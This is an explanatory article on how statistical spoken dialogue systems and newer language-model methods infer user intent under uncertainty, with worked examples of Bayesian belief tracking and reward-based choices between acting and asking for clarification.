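# What statistical dialogue systems research teaches about inferring user intent under uncertainty

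## How spoken dialogue systems work and how they misread people

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that talks with a person to get a task done. By 2010, people commonly used such systems by telephone to check a bank balance, find an airline gate or ask about a train. United Airlines ran one, named Simon, for claims about missing luggage. Because speech recognisers make mistakes, these programs had to act without ever being certain what the caller had said.

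Between about 2000 and 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge, AT&T and elsewhere treated this as a problem in probability. Their programs, known as statistical dialogue systems, kept a probability for each thing the caller might want and used those probabilities to choose what to say next. Today's assistants built on language models must also work out what a person wants from imperfect evidence and decide whether to go ahead or check first.

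### From a caller's words to a spoken reply

Suppose a caller to a flight-booking line says "Need a flight to Boston". Williams (2010) uses nearly this example in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* to explain the parts of a system. A speech recogniser first turns the sound into an N-best list, a ranked set of guesses at the words. The top guess might be "Book a flight to Austin", with the Boston sentence second. Each guess has a confidence score, the recogniser's estimate of how likely the guess is to be right. In Williams's illustration, Austin gets 0.80 and Boston 0.05. The score doesn't depend on the rest of the conversation, so Austin would keep its 0.80 even if the caller had been talking about Boston a minute earlier.

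A language understanding component then converts each guess into a compact notation for its meaning, such as flight(to=austin). The destination is a slot, a piece of information that the task needs. Other slots might be the date and time. *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)* (Young, 2010) gives an example from a Cambridge system for tourists, where a request for "an Italian somewhere near Trinity College" fills two slots, food and place.

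The dialogue manager receives these meanings, keeps a record of the conversation so far, and picks the system's next move using a rule called a policy. With Austin as the top-ranked destination, that move might be to confirm it with the caller. A language generator writes "So you want to fly to Austin, is that right?", and a synthesiser or a set of recordings supplies the voice. The caller's answer starts the cycle again.

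That question is an explicit confirmation, which *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) defines as a yes-or-no question to validate a piece of information. It takes up a turn, and callers will find it tedious to answer one for every slot. An implicit confirmation repeats the value and moves on, as in "flying from Boston … when would you like to leave?" This adds almost no time when the value is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to notice and object, and the recogniser has to get the objection right.

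### One reading, accepted or rejected

In a conventional system, a designer draws the conversation as a flow chart. Each box holds something for the system to say, and the arrows between boxes depend on the recogniser's output. The system typically uses only the top guess and its score. Bohus describes the usual arrangement as a series of thresholds. The system accepts the guess outright when the score is very high, confirms it implicitly when the score is fairly high, confirms it explicitly when the score is fairly low, and rejects the utterance when the score is very low. It ignores the rest of the N-best list, including the caller's "Boston". According to Williams, when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is further down the list about half the time.

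Flow charts also can't cover every situation a dialogue system may face. Williams estimates that a designer can think through between 100 and 1,000 situations, while a practical system may have ten billion or more possible things to say. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, call systems built from them expensive to build and often fragile in operation.

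Spoken dialogue systems can fail to understand a caller in two ways. In a misunderstanding, the system misinterprets the caller and carries on without detecting the error. In a non-understanding, it obtains no usable interpretation, so it can ask again. Bohus illustrates both with a system for booking conference rooms. A caller asks for a room "next Thursday", the recogniser returns "next Tuesday" with a score of 0.68, and the conversation continues until the system reads out a list of rooms for Tuesday. Another caller says "two", meaning the hour, and the recogniser returns "do you". The system can't extract a time from that, so the result is a non-understanding.

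A system can also deliberately create a non-understanding by rejecting a low-scoring guess. In another of Bohus's examples, a caller wants to check that a room has space for forty, a projector and a network connection. The recogniser garbles some of the wording but captures all three requirements. The guess scores only 0.14, so the system rejects it. The wrong Tuesday scored 0.68, so any threshold low enough to accept this request would also accept the wrong date. Raising the threshold reduces misunderstandings but produces more non-understandings, some of them from speech that the system had interpreted correctly.

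### "Athens in Akron"

A single undetected error can harm a dialogue. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2002) prints a call to the CMU Communicator, a Carnegie Mellon telephone system for planning air travel. The system asks whether the caller is a registered user. The caller is not, so the system asks for a full name, which the recogniser transcribes as "Athens in Akron".

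The system now has Athens as the destination and asks whether the caller means the one in Georgia or the one in Greece. The caller says "Neither". The recogniser gets this word right, but the system apologises for not catching the answer and repeats the question. The caller gives in and says "Georgia", and the system then announces a flight *from* Athens and asks where the caller would like to go. The caller asks to start over. On the second attempt, the caller gives the departure city as Hamilton, Ontario. The system recognises this as "Hilton Ontario" and, when the caller repeats it, as "Hilton". When the system asks a third time, the caller says "Toronto".

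The recogniser got six of the nine caller turns right, including every one between the lost name and the restart. Most of the damage came from the system treating its one wrong reading as fact and building on it. "Neither" was good evidence of an error, but the system had no way to use it. Bohus and Rudnicky attribute the failure to a system that "blindly trusts its inputs" and cannot judge how well the conversation is going.

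Williams reprints the start of the call and asks what a designer should have done. The system could have confirmed "Athens" explicitly, required a higher score before accepting it, or ignored place names when asking for a person's name. Any of these rules might have helped in this call, but it would also apply to every other call, where it might add a tedious question or discard a correct answer. Williams describes these choices as difficult design questions.

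Confirmation can also fail, because the caller's correction has to pass through the same faulty recogniser as the original request. In another Communicator call, which Bohus reports, someone wants to fly to Huntsville, a city missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. The recogniser returns "Seoul". The system confirms implicitly, saying that the caller is travelling to Seoul and asking for the day. The caller protests and names Birmingham instead, but the recogniser picks up little more than "P_M", and the system replies, "traveling in the afternoon". A few turns later it offers a Korean Airlines flight to Seoul.

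### How common the errors were

Bohus says he chose the Huntsville call because it shows many problems in a few turns, but that such breakdowns were not at all uncommon. In the Communicator recordings, 32% of utterances contained an understanding error, and 66% of sessions had at least one. In 26% of sessions, the conversation broke down completely and the caller failed to complete the task. Four other systems in Bohus's comparison had error rates between 25% and 36%.

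Williams, then at AT&T, gives figures for three grammars from systems in commercial use, which might have been better than research prototypes. A grammar here is the list of words and phrases that the recogniser can handle after a particular question.

| Figures from Williams | Yes or no | City and state | "How may I help you?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings | 2 | about 30,000 | about 250 |
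| Callers' speech that fits the grammar | 92.3% | 91.0% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy when it fits | 99.8% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Correct results accepted | 89.6% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| False accepts | 1.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Even the yes/no question, the easiest kind to ask over the phone, produced a wrong result about one time in thirteen. The recogniser was almost perfect when the caller said something like "yes" or "nope", so most of the errors came from other kinds of input. Callers add information ("Yes and I'm leaving tomorrow"), turn away to speak to a colleague, hesitate or say nothing, and there may be a television on in the room. A recogniser that can only return some version of yes or no may well return one of them even when the caller said neither. For the other two questions, more than a fifth of the results were wrong.

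The last two rows show how well the confidence scores separated correct results from errors. The numbers fit if both rows are shares of all utterances, though the table leaves this unstated. On that assumption, out of 1,000 answers to the city question, the recogniser got 776 right, and the system rejected 173 of those. It also rejected most of the 224 errors but accepted 49. With the open question, "How may I help you?", the system rejected fewer correct answers but accepted 83 of 223 wrong ones, more than a third. A designer could move the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake, but this would increase the other. No threshold could accept all the correct results and reject all the errors, as Williams shows with a curve for one deployed system.

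### Three things to be uncertain about

A system can also misread a person after getting every word right. Young and colleagues break the belief update, the calculation that revises a system's probabilities after each turn, into parts that address separate uncertainties. One part models recognition errors, to account for uncertainty about what the person said. Another models how a user with a given goal is likely to talk, which helps the system infer what the person meant. A third models the chance that the person's goal has changed.

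The Communicator call contains all three. The system misheard a name as "Athens in Akron", which is an error about what the person said. If the caller had clearly said "Athens", the system still would not have known whether that meant Georgia or Greece. The switch from Hamilton to Toronto looks like a change of goal, although the caller had probably given up on being understood. In the Huntsville call, Bohus interprets an earlier switch, from Urbana Champaign to Chicago, the same way. A recognition error can therefore change what the person asks for, which makes the three harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

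Speech researchers focused mostly on uncertainty about words, and with good reason. Young and colleagues cite word error rates of 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. Many researchers simplified the other sources of uncertainty. In *Spoken Dialogue Management as Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2001) built a tour guide program on the assumption that the user's intention stays fixed until the system has dealt with the request. Later systems often made a similar assumption. Researchers gave some attention to meaning, and Young remarks that users will often be unclear about their own requirements, but there is limited room for ambiguity when a system covers only flights or restaurants.

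When someone types a request to a language model, there is little doubt about what they said, apart from typos. But "Delete the old drafts" still leaves open which drafts count as old, and the person may decide ten minutes later to keep one of them. Findings about misheard words therefore apply less directly to typed assistants than findings about vague or changing goals do. An assistant that takes spoken requests has to deal with all three uncertainties.

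### A short chronology

Young and colleagues credit Stephen Pulman with the first call, in 1996, for dialogue systems to represent uncertainty explicitly. Soon afterwards, several groups, including Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek at Microsoft, were using Bayesian networks (graphs of linked probabilities) to infer what users wanted.

A second line of work, on how a system should choose its actions, began in the late 1990s. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem, using a Markov decision process, a model of choosing actions over time when the current state is known. A program could then learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from data instead of following a designer's chart. But the program still relied on a single interpretation of the conversation, and interest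 in the approach faded as the lack of any model of uncertainty began to limit performance.

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines the two lines of work and drops the assumption that the state is known. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) applied it to a nursing-home robot whose microphone picked up a lot of background noise. The hidden state was the user's intention, which the robot had to infer from what it heard. Earlier systems had ignored the recogniser's scores or only compared them with a threshold. A year later, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP in their tour guide. Both systems were tiny by commercial standards, with 13 states for the robot and 40 for the guide, and it took most of the decade to make the method work on problems of realistic size.

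By 2010, POMDP systems were answering calls from the public on a bus information line in Pittsburgh. From 2013, research groups used shared sets of recorded dialogues to test their methods for tracking the user's goal. Assistants built on large language models came into wide public use from late 2022. They take requests on almost any subject and have no fixed list of slots to fill.

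## Theory: keeping a probability for each possible goal

A statistical dialogue system keeps a probability for each possible user goal, which is what the caller wants from the whole conversation. Researchers call these probabilities the system's belief state. In the flight example, the goal is a trip to Boston, and the caller might say "Need a flight to Boston", "Boston" or just "yes", depending on what the system has asked. Belief tracking means updating the probabilities after each turn.

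### The belief update

Suppose the system has just taken some action a, such as asking "Where to?", and the recogniser has returned o, an N-best list with its scores. Write b(g) for the probability of goal g before this turn, and b′(g) for its probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by the chance that a caller with goal g would have led to this output:

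b′(g) ∝ P(o | g, a) · b(g)

The system works this out for every goal and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The chance of the output given the goal is awkward to estimate directly, because it depends both on how people talk and on how the recogniser mishears them. The link between the two is u, the words that the caller really spoke. The system never observes u, so it adds up all the possibilities:

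P(o | g, a) = Σᵤ P(o | u) · P(u | g, a)

This assumes that once the words are fixed, the goal makes no further difference to what the recogniser returns. Putting the two lines together gives the belief update:

b′(g) ∝ Σᵤ P(o | u) · P(u | g, a) · b(g)

The new belief in a goal is proportional to a sum over everything the caller might have said. Each term is the product of the recogniser's probability for those words, the probability that someone with this goal would say them, and the old belief in the goal.

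The term P(o | u) describes the recogniser's mistakes. A designer can get the numbers by transcribing calls and counting how often the recogniser mistakes each phrase for each other phrase. As a shortcut, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, use the scores on the N-best list. They add a "null" entry for everything the caller might have said that isn't on the list, so that one very bad recognition can't rule out the truth.

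P(u | g, a) is a model of the user. It lets the system learn from replies that don't mention a city, because someone who wants Boston and hears "Austin, is that right?" will nearly always say no. In the "Athens in Akron" call, it would have pushed the belief in Athens close to zero when the caller answered "Neither" to a choice between Georgia and Greece, because someone who wanted either Athens would be very unlikely to say that. In the Hidden Information State system, the user model has two parts. One is the frequency with which each type of reply follows each type of prompt, which the designers estimate from recorded dialogues. The other is 1 if the reply fits the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

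The old belief, b(g), summarizes the evidence from earlier turns. On the first turn it is a prior, which a designer might base on how often people ask for each thing. Without such figures, the designer can start with equal probabilities.

The old belief supplies the context that the confidence score lacks. In the earlier example, the recogniser gave Austin 0.80 and Boston 0.05. Suppose that these are the only two cities, that callers name either one equally readily, and that earlier turns had already brought Boston to 0.98. Boston then gets 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and Austin gets 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. Dividing each by their total gives Boston a probability of 0.75, so the mishearing has lowered the system's belief in Boston but hasn't made it switch to Austin.

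### A voicemail caller, heard three times

Jason Williams and Steve Young worked through a very small example in 2007. A caller has listened to a voicemail message and wants either to save or delete it. Based on past calls, the system starts with a probability of 0.65 for "save" and 0.35 for "delete". The recogniser mishears "save" as "delete" with probability 0.2, and "delete" as "save" with probability 0.3. Callers here always say what they want, so the sum over possible words has only one term for each goal.

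The system asks what to do with the message, and the recogniser returns "delete". The chance of getting "delete" is 0.2 if the caller wants to save and 0.7 if the caller wants to delete. Multiplying each chance by that goal's earlier probability gives 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 for "save" and 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 for "delete". Dividing each by their total of 0.375 gives new probabilities of 0.347 for "save" and 0.653 for "delete". The system asks twice more, and the recogniser returns "save" both times.

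| Recogniser returns | Belief in "save" | Belief in "delete" |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first answer) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| "delete" | 0.347 | 0.653 |
| "save" | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| "save" | 0.79 | 0.21 |

After the second answer, the recogniser has returned each word once, but the belief in "save" is lower than it was at the start because a "delete" result is stronger evidence than a "save" result. Hearing "delete" multiplies the odds on "delete" by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while hearing "save" multiplies the odds on "save" by only 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A system that only counted how often each word was returned would give the two results equal weight.

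The order of the answers makes no difference. If the recogniser had returned "save", "save" and then "delete", the belief would still have ended up at 0.79. Whether 0.79 is high enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to delete a message the caller wanted to keep, which Williams and Young handle with rewards.

### What a threshold throws away

On a noisy line, a recogniser might get a two-way choice right only 60% of the time. A conventional system with a 70% confidence threshold will reject each answer and ask again, and after three attempts it has no more information than when it started. Belief tracking can combine the weak evidence from each answer into fairly good evidence. If the errors are independent, three answers that agree raise the probability of that choice from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.69, then 0.77.

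The system can also use the confidence score to decide how much weight to give an answer. Earlier systems often sorted scores into high, medium and low buckets, but nobody had a principled way to choose the boundaries. Williams, Poupart and Young's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management* replaced the buckets with two curves, one for the scores the recogniser gives when it is right, which cluster towards 1, and one for the scores it gives when it is wrong, which cluster towards 0. The belief update uses the height of each curve at the observed score, along with the error rate.

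Suppose a voicemail recogniser mishears either word, "save" or "delete", 30% of the time, and its scores follow exponential curves of the kind they used, with the constant that controls the steepness of both curves set to 2. If the recogniser returns "save" with a score of 0.9, the odds on "save" are multiplied by 11.6. A score of 0.4, which many systems would reject, still multiplies them by 1.6. A score of 0.1 cuts them by about half, because such a low score suggests that the recogniser misheard "delete". A system that discards low-scoring results loses the evidence in both of these last two cases. The calculation relies on scores that behave as the curves predict, and a recogniser that gives high scores to its errors will shift the belief toward the wrong goal.

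### What the hidden state contains, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually split the hidden state, which the system can't observe directly, into the user's goal, the user's last action (what the person really said) and the history of the dialogue. The history records, for example, whether the caller has mentioned a destination and whether the system has confirmed it. Without it, a system might try to confirm a city that nobody had mentioned.

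Splitting the state this way makes the model much smaller, since each part depends on only a few of the others. It also builds in several assumptions about people and recognisers, any of which can be wrong.

One assumption is that a recognition error depends only on what the caller said in that turn. The update therefore treats errors in different turns as independent and counts repetition as new evidence. But if a caller's accent causes a recognition error once, it will probably do so again. In the voicemail example, a second "save" with the same cause as the first should have counted for little or nothing.

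The common assumption that the goal is fixed can also fail. The Hidden Information State system defines a dialogue as the interaction needed to satisfy one goal, so the goal cannot change within a dialogue. A caller's change of mind then looks exactly like a series of recognition errors. Suppose the voicemail system has reached 0.999 for "save" and the caller decides to delete the message instead. The recogniser would have to return "delete" six times before the belief in "save" fell below one half. If the model allows a 5% chance that the goal changes between turns, three times is enough. This requires only a small change to the formula, replacing b(g) with a sum over the goals the caller might have had a moment ago, where the probability of each goal is multiplied by the chance of switching from it to g. The drawback is that the belief between turns can never rise above 0.95, even for a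 caller who knows exactly what they want.

The user model is a simplification too. Williams and colleagues assume that what people say depends only on their goal and the system's last prompt, so the model expects a caller whom the system has misheard three times to talk like one whom it has understood perfectly. The person who gave up on Hamilton and said "Toronto" did not fit this model. A zero probability in the user model is especially harmful. If the designers decided that nobody with a certain goal would ever use a certain phrase, and someone does, the system rules out that goal and no later evidence can bring it back.

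Finally, the model must include the user's true goal. Suppose the voicemail caller wants to forward the message to a colleague. The probabilities for "save" and "delete" will still add up to 1, and whichever fits the noise slightly better will gradually become more probable. The null entry in the Hidden Information State system doesn't help, because it covers words missing from the N-best list, not goals missing from the model.

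### Making the update fast enough

Even with a complete list, the update can be too slow to run during a phone call. Williams and colleagues tested their method on a travel system with only three cities. There were six possible itineraries, 18 things the caller might say and 18 dialogue histories, which makes 1,944 combinations. With a thousand cities, there would be 999,000 itineraries before counting what the caller might say or the dialogue histories. Designers therefore needed approximations, and two became common.

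The Hidden Information State system groups goals into partitions and treats every goal in a partition as equally likely until something separates them. At the start, a single partition contains every venue in town and has a probability of 1. When a caller seems to ask for a bar, the system moves the bars into their own partition with a probability of 0.4, the share of requests its designers had set for bars, and leaves 0.6 with everything else. These probabilities don't yet account for what the caller said, so the system then applies the belief update to the new partitions. It never has to distinguish between Chinese and Italian restaurants if nobody mentions food.

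Young, Schatzmann and colleagues include a dialogue in which the method recovers from errors. The caller asks for a restaurant and the system replies, "You want a hotel?" The same thing happens when the caller repeats the request. By the fourth turn the two goals have similar probabilities, so the system asks the caller to choose. Meanwhile the caller has mentioned Russian food, which raises the probability of a Russian restaurant, and the system eventually recommends one. No designer wrote a recovery procedure for this, but the caller had to ask for a restaurant three times to offset one early mistake.

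Young and colleagues note in their 2013 review that the number of partitions grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue, so the system has to prune the unlikely ones. But pruning can discard a value that is likely overall. Suppose the caller almost certainly wants Chinese food, but the system is unsure about the area, the price and the type of venue. The probability of "Chinese" is then spread over many partitions, each of which may look unlikely enough to remove. A later method avoids this by first adding up the probability of each slot value across all the partitions, then pruning only the values that are unlikely overall.

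The other approach keeps separate probabilities for each slot. Blaise Thomson and Steve Young used it in a system called Bayesian Update of Dialogue State, or BUDS. Ten slots with ten values each allow ten billion possible goals, but the system stores only a hundred probabilities. It doesn't have to prune anything, so every value of every slot keeps a nonzero probability.

BUDS gives up most of the connections between slots. Suppose the recogniser can't decide whether the caller said "Chinese in the north" or "Italian in the south". A system that stores food and area separately will record Chinese and Italian as equally likely, and north and south as equally likely. It therefore gives a quarter of the probability each to Chinese food in the south and Italian food in the north, though the caller said neither. A designer can add links between slots. In the tourist system that Young and colleagues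 describe, the food and the area each depend on the type of venue but not on each other. Such links often make the exact calculation too slow again, so the system uses loopy belief propagation, an approximate method that repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in each part of the network to fit its neighbours.

Partitions can represent any connection between slots, but they cover only the more likely goals in detail. BUDS covers every value because it limits which connections it represents to a few. Some later systems combined the two approaches, for instance by keeping a short list of likely values within each slot.

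### When nobody can list the goals

Both approaches start with a designer who writes down the slots and their possible values. That is reasonable for restaurants but impossible for a general assistant, because different requests need different slots. For "Delete the old drafts", the slots might include the age at which a draft counts as old, whether shared drafts count, whether the person wants the drafts gone for good, and whether one of them is the only copy of something.

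*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in robotics, in cases where the robot doesn't know the set of possible goals and the set may be infinite. Its method infers a person's goal from what they do as well as what they say.

An assistant can skip the list and have a language model read the conversation and respond, but the model may pick one reading too early. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) calls this "early posterior collapse", meaning that the model behaves as if an ambiguous request had only one possible interpretation. The flow-chart system that accepted "Athens" failed in a similar way.

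Several research groups have tried to combine the strengths of both approaches. A language model proposes a handful of possible intents in ordinary sentences, and a separate step assigns them probabilities, using the same update as older systems. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives this update as Bayes' rule, in which the old belief in an intent is multiplied by the probability that a user with that intent would act as this user did. The paper explains that this can't be calculated directly because there are too many possible intents to go through and nobody has a trustworthy prior or user model for them.

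When their system, REVOIR, answers ambiguous questions, it approximates the belief with five hypotheses at a time. A language model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system divides each score by the total. This is simple, but the results are only loosely probabilities. If one hypothesis scores 10 and the other four score 2, the best gets just 0.56. The researchers preferred these scores to the probabilities a language model gives to text, because those can shift with typos or sentence length.

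*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does use text probabilities. Its system instructs a language model to act as a user with a particular need and measures how probable the person's actual reply is under that instruction. This is very close to P(u | g, a) in the older formula. To stop long replies from dominating, the system averages over the tokens, the pieces of words that the model processes, which reduces the differences between needs. If a reply of 20 tokens is about 400 times as probable under one need as under another, averaging shrinks that ratio to about 1.35. The old belief doesn't appear in the paper's formula either, so earlier turns affect the result only because they are part of the model's input.

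*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has the model compare two candidate sets of goals at a time and choose the more likely one. The method then turns these choices into a probability distribution, without asking the model for numbers.

### How BALAR builds and updates its list

BALAR (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) is the system most similar to the older ones. *BALAR* compares it directly with BUDS. A designer had to fix the slots and values in BUDS in advance, whereas BALAR has a language model write them for each new request.

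The paper's running example is a patient who writes, "I've been having headaches lately. What could it be?" Before asking anything, the language model proposes a few dimensions, which serve as slots. One is the trigger pattern, with the values acute, chronic and episodic. The model labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely", and the program converts the labels into weights and then into prior probabilities. The model also writes questions, each with a few possible answers. For each value of each dimension, it labels how likely a patient with that value would be to give each answer. These labels become the user model. Designers of older systems took such numbers from recorded dialogues, whereas here they come from a language model's judgement.

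The patient replies freely and never sees the list of answers. The model reads the reply and labels how well it matches each answer on the list, and the program computes

b′(θ) ∝ Σᵧ w(y) · K(y | θ) · b(θ)

where θ is one combination of values, y is an answer on the list, w(y) is how well the reply matches it, and K(y | θ) is the chance of that answer from a patient described by θ. This has the same form as the update for telephone systems. The matching weights stand in for the recogniser's N-best list, because a typed reply such as "mostly, I suppose" can leave it unclear which answer the person meant even when every letter is correct.

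Suppose the labels "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely" stand for weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the three trigger patterns start out equally likely. The system asks whether the headaches come and go. The model labels "yes" likely and "no" unlikely for an episodic pattern, the reverse for a chronic one, and both neutral for an acute one. A vague answer should change the probabilities only a little. If the reply looks like a probable "yes", with a weight of 0.8 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", episodic rises from 0.33 to 0.45, chronic falls to 0.21 and acute stays at 0.33.

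Unlike BUDS, BALAR keeps a probability for every combination of values, so it can represent connections between dimensions that emerge during the conversation. This is feasible because there are few combinations. Five dimensions with three values each make only 243.

### When the true intent was never proposed

Evidence can't raise the probability of a possibility that isn't on the list. BALAR addresses this with a step called EXPAND, which adds a dimension partway through the conversation. The program compares the entropy of its current belief, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, with the entropy low enough to count as confident. It then estimates how much of that gap its best remaining question would close, and expands if the gap is too large for the remaining rounds. For example, if the gap is 1.2 bits, ten rounds are left and the best question is expected to remove 0.1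 bits, the existing questions can remove at most about 1 bit, so BALAR would try to add a new dimension.

The model then reads the conversation so far and proposes another dimension with its own values and prior. The program multiplies the new prior into the existing belief, has the model fill in the missing tables, and generates questions about the new dimension. At first this increases uncertainty, because there are more combinations to consider.

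Echarghaoui and colleagues tested the step on 140 medical cases in which a language model played the patient. BALAR chose the right answer in 67.9% of cases with EXPAND and 58.6% without it, a difference of about 13 cases. Each figure has a standard error of around four percentage points. The version without EXPAND also lost the extra questions, so some of the gain may have come from better questions and not from the wider list. The unknown in these cases was a diagnosis, which differs somewhat from what a person wants an assistant to do. Still, the result suggests that the model's first list often leaves out something important.

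EXPAND responds to lasting uncertainty, which a missing intent doesn't always cause. If the patient's answers happen to fit one of the listed explanations well, the belief settles on that explanation, the gap closes and BALAR gives its answer. The same would happen to the voicemail caller who wanted to forward a message if their replies kept sounding like "save".

Xu and colleagues' system can catch some of these cases because it adds a newly proposed need whenever that need explains the latest reply better than the best one on the list, even if the system was already confident. If the list is full, the least probable need drops out. REVOIR goes further and has the model propose hypotheses again on every turn, keeping or discarding the old ones. It then rescores them all against the whole conversation, so the person's early replies can still count as evidence for an intent proposed late.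 But proposing again doesn't guarantee finding anything new. *BED-LLM* (2025), which samples hypotheses and filters out the invalid ones, makes up to three attempts to get at least 15 hypotheses and may still end up with fewer in later turns.

All these methods rely on the language model eventually proposing the right intent. Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that, if the new dimensions meet an independence condition, repeated expansion captures at least a certain fraction of what the best possible set would add. This guaranteed minimum is 63% if the model's proposals are perfect and 18% if they are a fifth as useful as the best available. In their experiments, the same model wrote the original list, judged the patient's replies and suggested what might be missing, so if it missed an intent the first time, it could easily miss it again.

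## Theory: when to act, confirm or ask

By the end of the voicemail example, the system's belief in "save" had reached 0.79. It could save the message or take another turn to make sure. Statistical systems make this choice by giving each outcome a numerical reward and picking the action with the highest expected total reward.

### What each mistake costs

Jason Williams and Steve Young gave their voicemail system these rewards:

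| System's action | Caller wants to save | Caller wants to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Save the message | +5 | −10 |
| Delete the message | −20 | +5 |
| Ask again | −1 | −1 |

A wrong deletion costs twice as much as a wrong save, which makes sense because the caller can still delete a saved message later. To find the expected reward of an action, the system multiplies each reward by the probability of that goal and adds the results. Write p for the belief in "delete", so that the belief in "save" is 1 − p:

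Save: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Delete: 5p − 20(1 − p) = 25p − 20

Deleting and saving have equal expected reward when p, the probability that the caller wants to delete the message, is 0.625. "Delete" becomes the likelier goal once p passes 0.5, but the system should still prefer saving to deleting until p passes 0.625, because a wrong deletion loses more than a wrong save. Deleting a message the caller wanted to keep earns −20 instead of +5, a loss of 25. Saving one the caller wanted to delete earns −10 instead of +5, a loss of 15. The threshold is therefore 25/(25 + 15) = 0.625.

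The better of two actions can still have a negative expected reward. At a belief of 0.625 in "delete", saving and deleting each have an expected reward of about −4.4. If the system could do nothing instead, for a reward of zero, deleting would be worthwhile only above a belief of 0.8 in "delete", and saving only above about 0.67 in "save". Between these thresholds, either action is worse on average than doing nothing. At a belief of 0.79 in "save", saving has an expected reward of about +1.9.

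The worse an error would be, the more certain a system should be before it acts. An action that gains r when it is right and loses c when it is wrong beats doing nothing only if the probability of being right is above c/(c + r). With r at 5, a loss of 20 gives the threshold of 0.8 above, a loss of 95 gives 0.95, and a loss of 495 gives 0.99.

### Looking ahead

Asking earns a reward of −1 whatever the caller wants, so any benefit must come from how the system uses the answer. In Williams and Young's full model, the caller goes on to further messages and later rewards count for slightly less. The calculation below ignores both features.

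Before the first answer, p is 0.35. Saving at once is worth 5 − 15 × 0.35 = −0.25, and deleting at once is worth −11.25. A system that has to act immediately should therefore save.

Now suppose the system asks one question and then acts. Given the error rates from the previous section, the recogniser will return "save" with probability 0.625 and "delete" with probability 0.375.

- After "save", p falls to 0.168. Saving is worth 5 − 15 × 0.168 = 2.48.
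- After "delete", p rises to 0.653. Deleting is worth 25 × 0.653 − 20 = −3.67, and saving would be worth −4.8, so the system deletes.

The average is 0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 3.67 = 0.175. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves about −0.83, so asking looks worse than saving straight away.

Nearly all the trouble comes from the second case, where the system deletes a message while only 65% sure. Suppose it may ask again there. The recogniser will return another "delete" with probability 0.527, which raises p to 0.868 and makes deleting worth 1.71. Otherwise it returns "save", p drops to 0.414, and saving is worth −1.21. Averaging these and subtracting 1 for the extra question gives 0.527 × 1.71 − 0.473 × 1.21 − 1 = −0.67. That is still negative, but much better than −3.67. Putting it back into the earlier calculation gives

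0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 0.67 − 1 ≈ +0.30

and asking now beats saving at once. The first question was a bad idea only as long as the system couldn't follow it up.

The rewards hide what happens to callers, so it helps to count the outcomes. For every 10,000 callers, the three plans would give:

| Plan | Right | Wrongly saved | Wrongly deleted | Questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
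| Save at once | 6,500 | 3,500 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ask once, then act | 7,650 | 1,050 | 1,300 | 10,000 | −0.83 |
| Ask, and check any "delete" | 7,955 | 1,785 | 260 | 13,750 | +0.30 |

The best of these plans double-checks a deletion but not a save. This follows from the rewards and the error rates, not from a hand-written rule. Asking a third question when the caller's two answers were recognized as "delete" and then "save" would raise the average reward only slightly further, to about +0.37.

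Like the belief update, this analysis assumes that the recogniser's errors are independent. At the opposite extreme, a caller whose "save" is misrecognised as "delete" once will get the same result every time. The second question then gives no new information, and the plan that checks any "delete" wrongly deletes 1,300 messages instead of 260. Its average reward falls to −1.20, the worst in the table, because it was planned with a wrong model of the recogniser's errors.

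### Greedy choice, planning and fixed thresholds

A designer can avoid these calculations by writing a rule instead. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz describe the usual kind, in which the system asks a question if the confidence score is below n and it has not asked that question more than m times. They object that nobody knows how to choose n and m, or how well such a rule will perform.

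Their alternative is to choose the action with the highest expected utility (the same thing as reward) at every turn. In DeepListener, their system for spoken commands, the actions include confirming the most likely command, offering a choice between the top two, and asking the user to repeat or rephrase. The designer assigns each action a utility for each possible user intention. In one session, DeepListener had offered to schedule a meeting and picked up a muffled "yes". Agreement was now the most likely intention, but DeepListener asked the user to repeat the answer because doing so had the higher expected utility. After the user replied with a clear "sure", it went ahead.

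This method is greedy, meaning that it optimises one turn at a time. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, it takes the stakes into account, but it doesn't account for how a question might affect later turns. If the voicemail system applied this method to its table of rewards, it would compare −0.25 for saving with −1 for asking, and save every message without asking. A designer can correct this by giving questions a higher utility, but then has to guess how useful the answers will be, and the same utility would apply even on a line so noisy that the answers were worthless.

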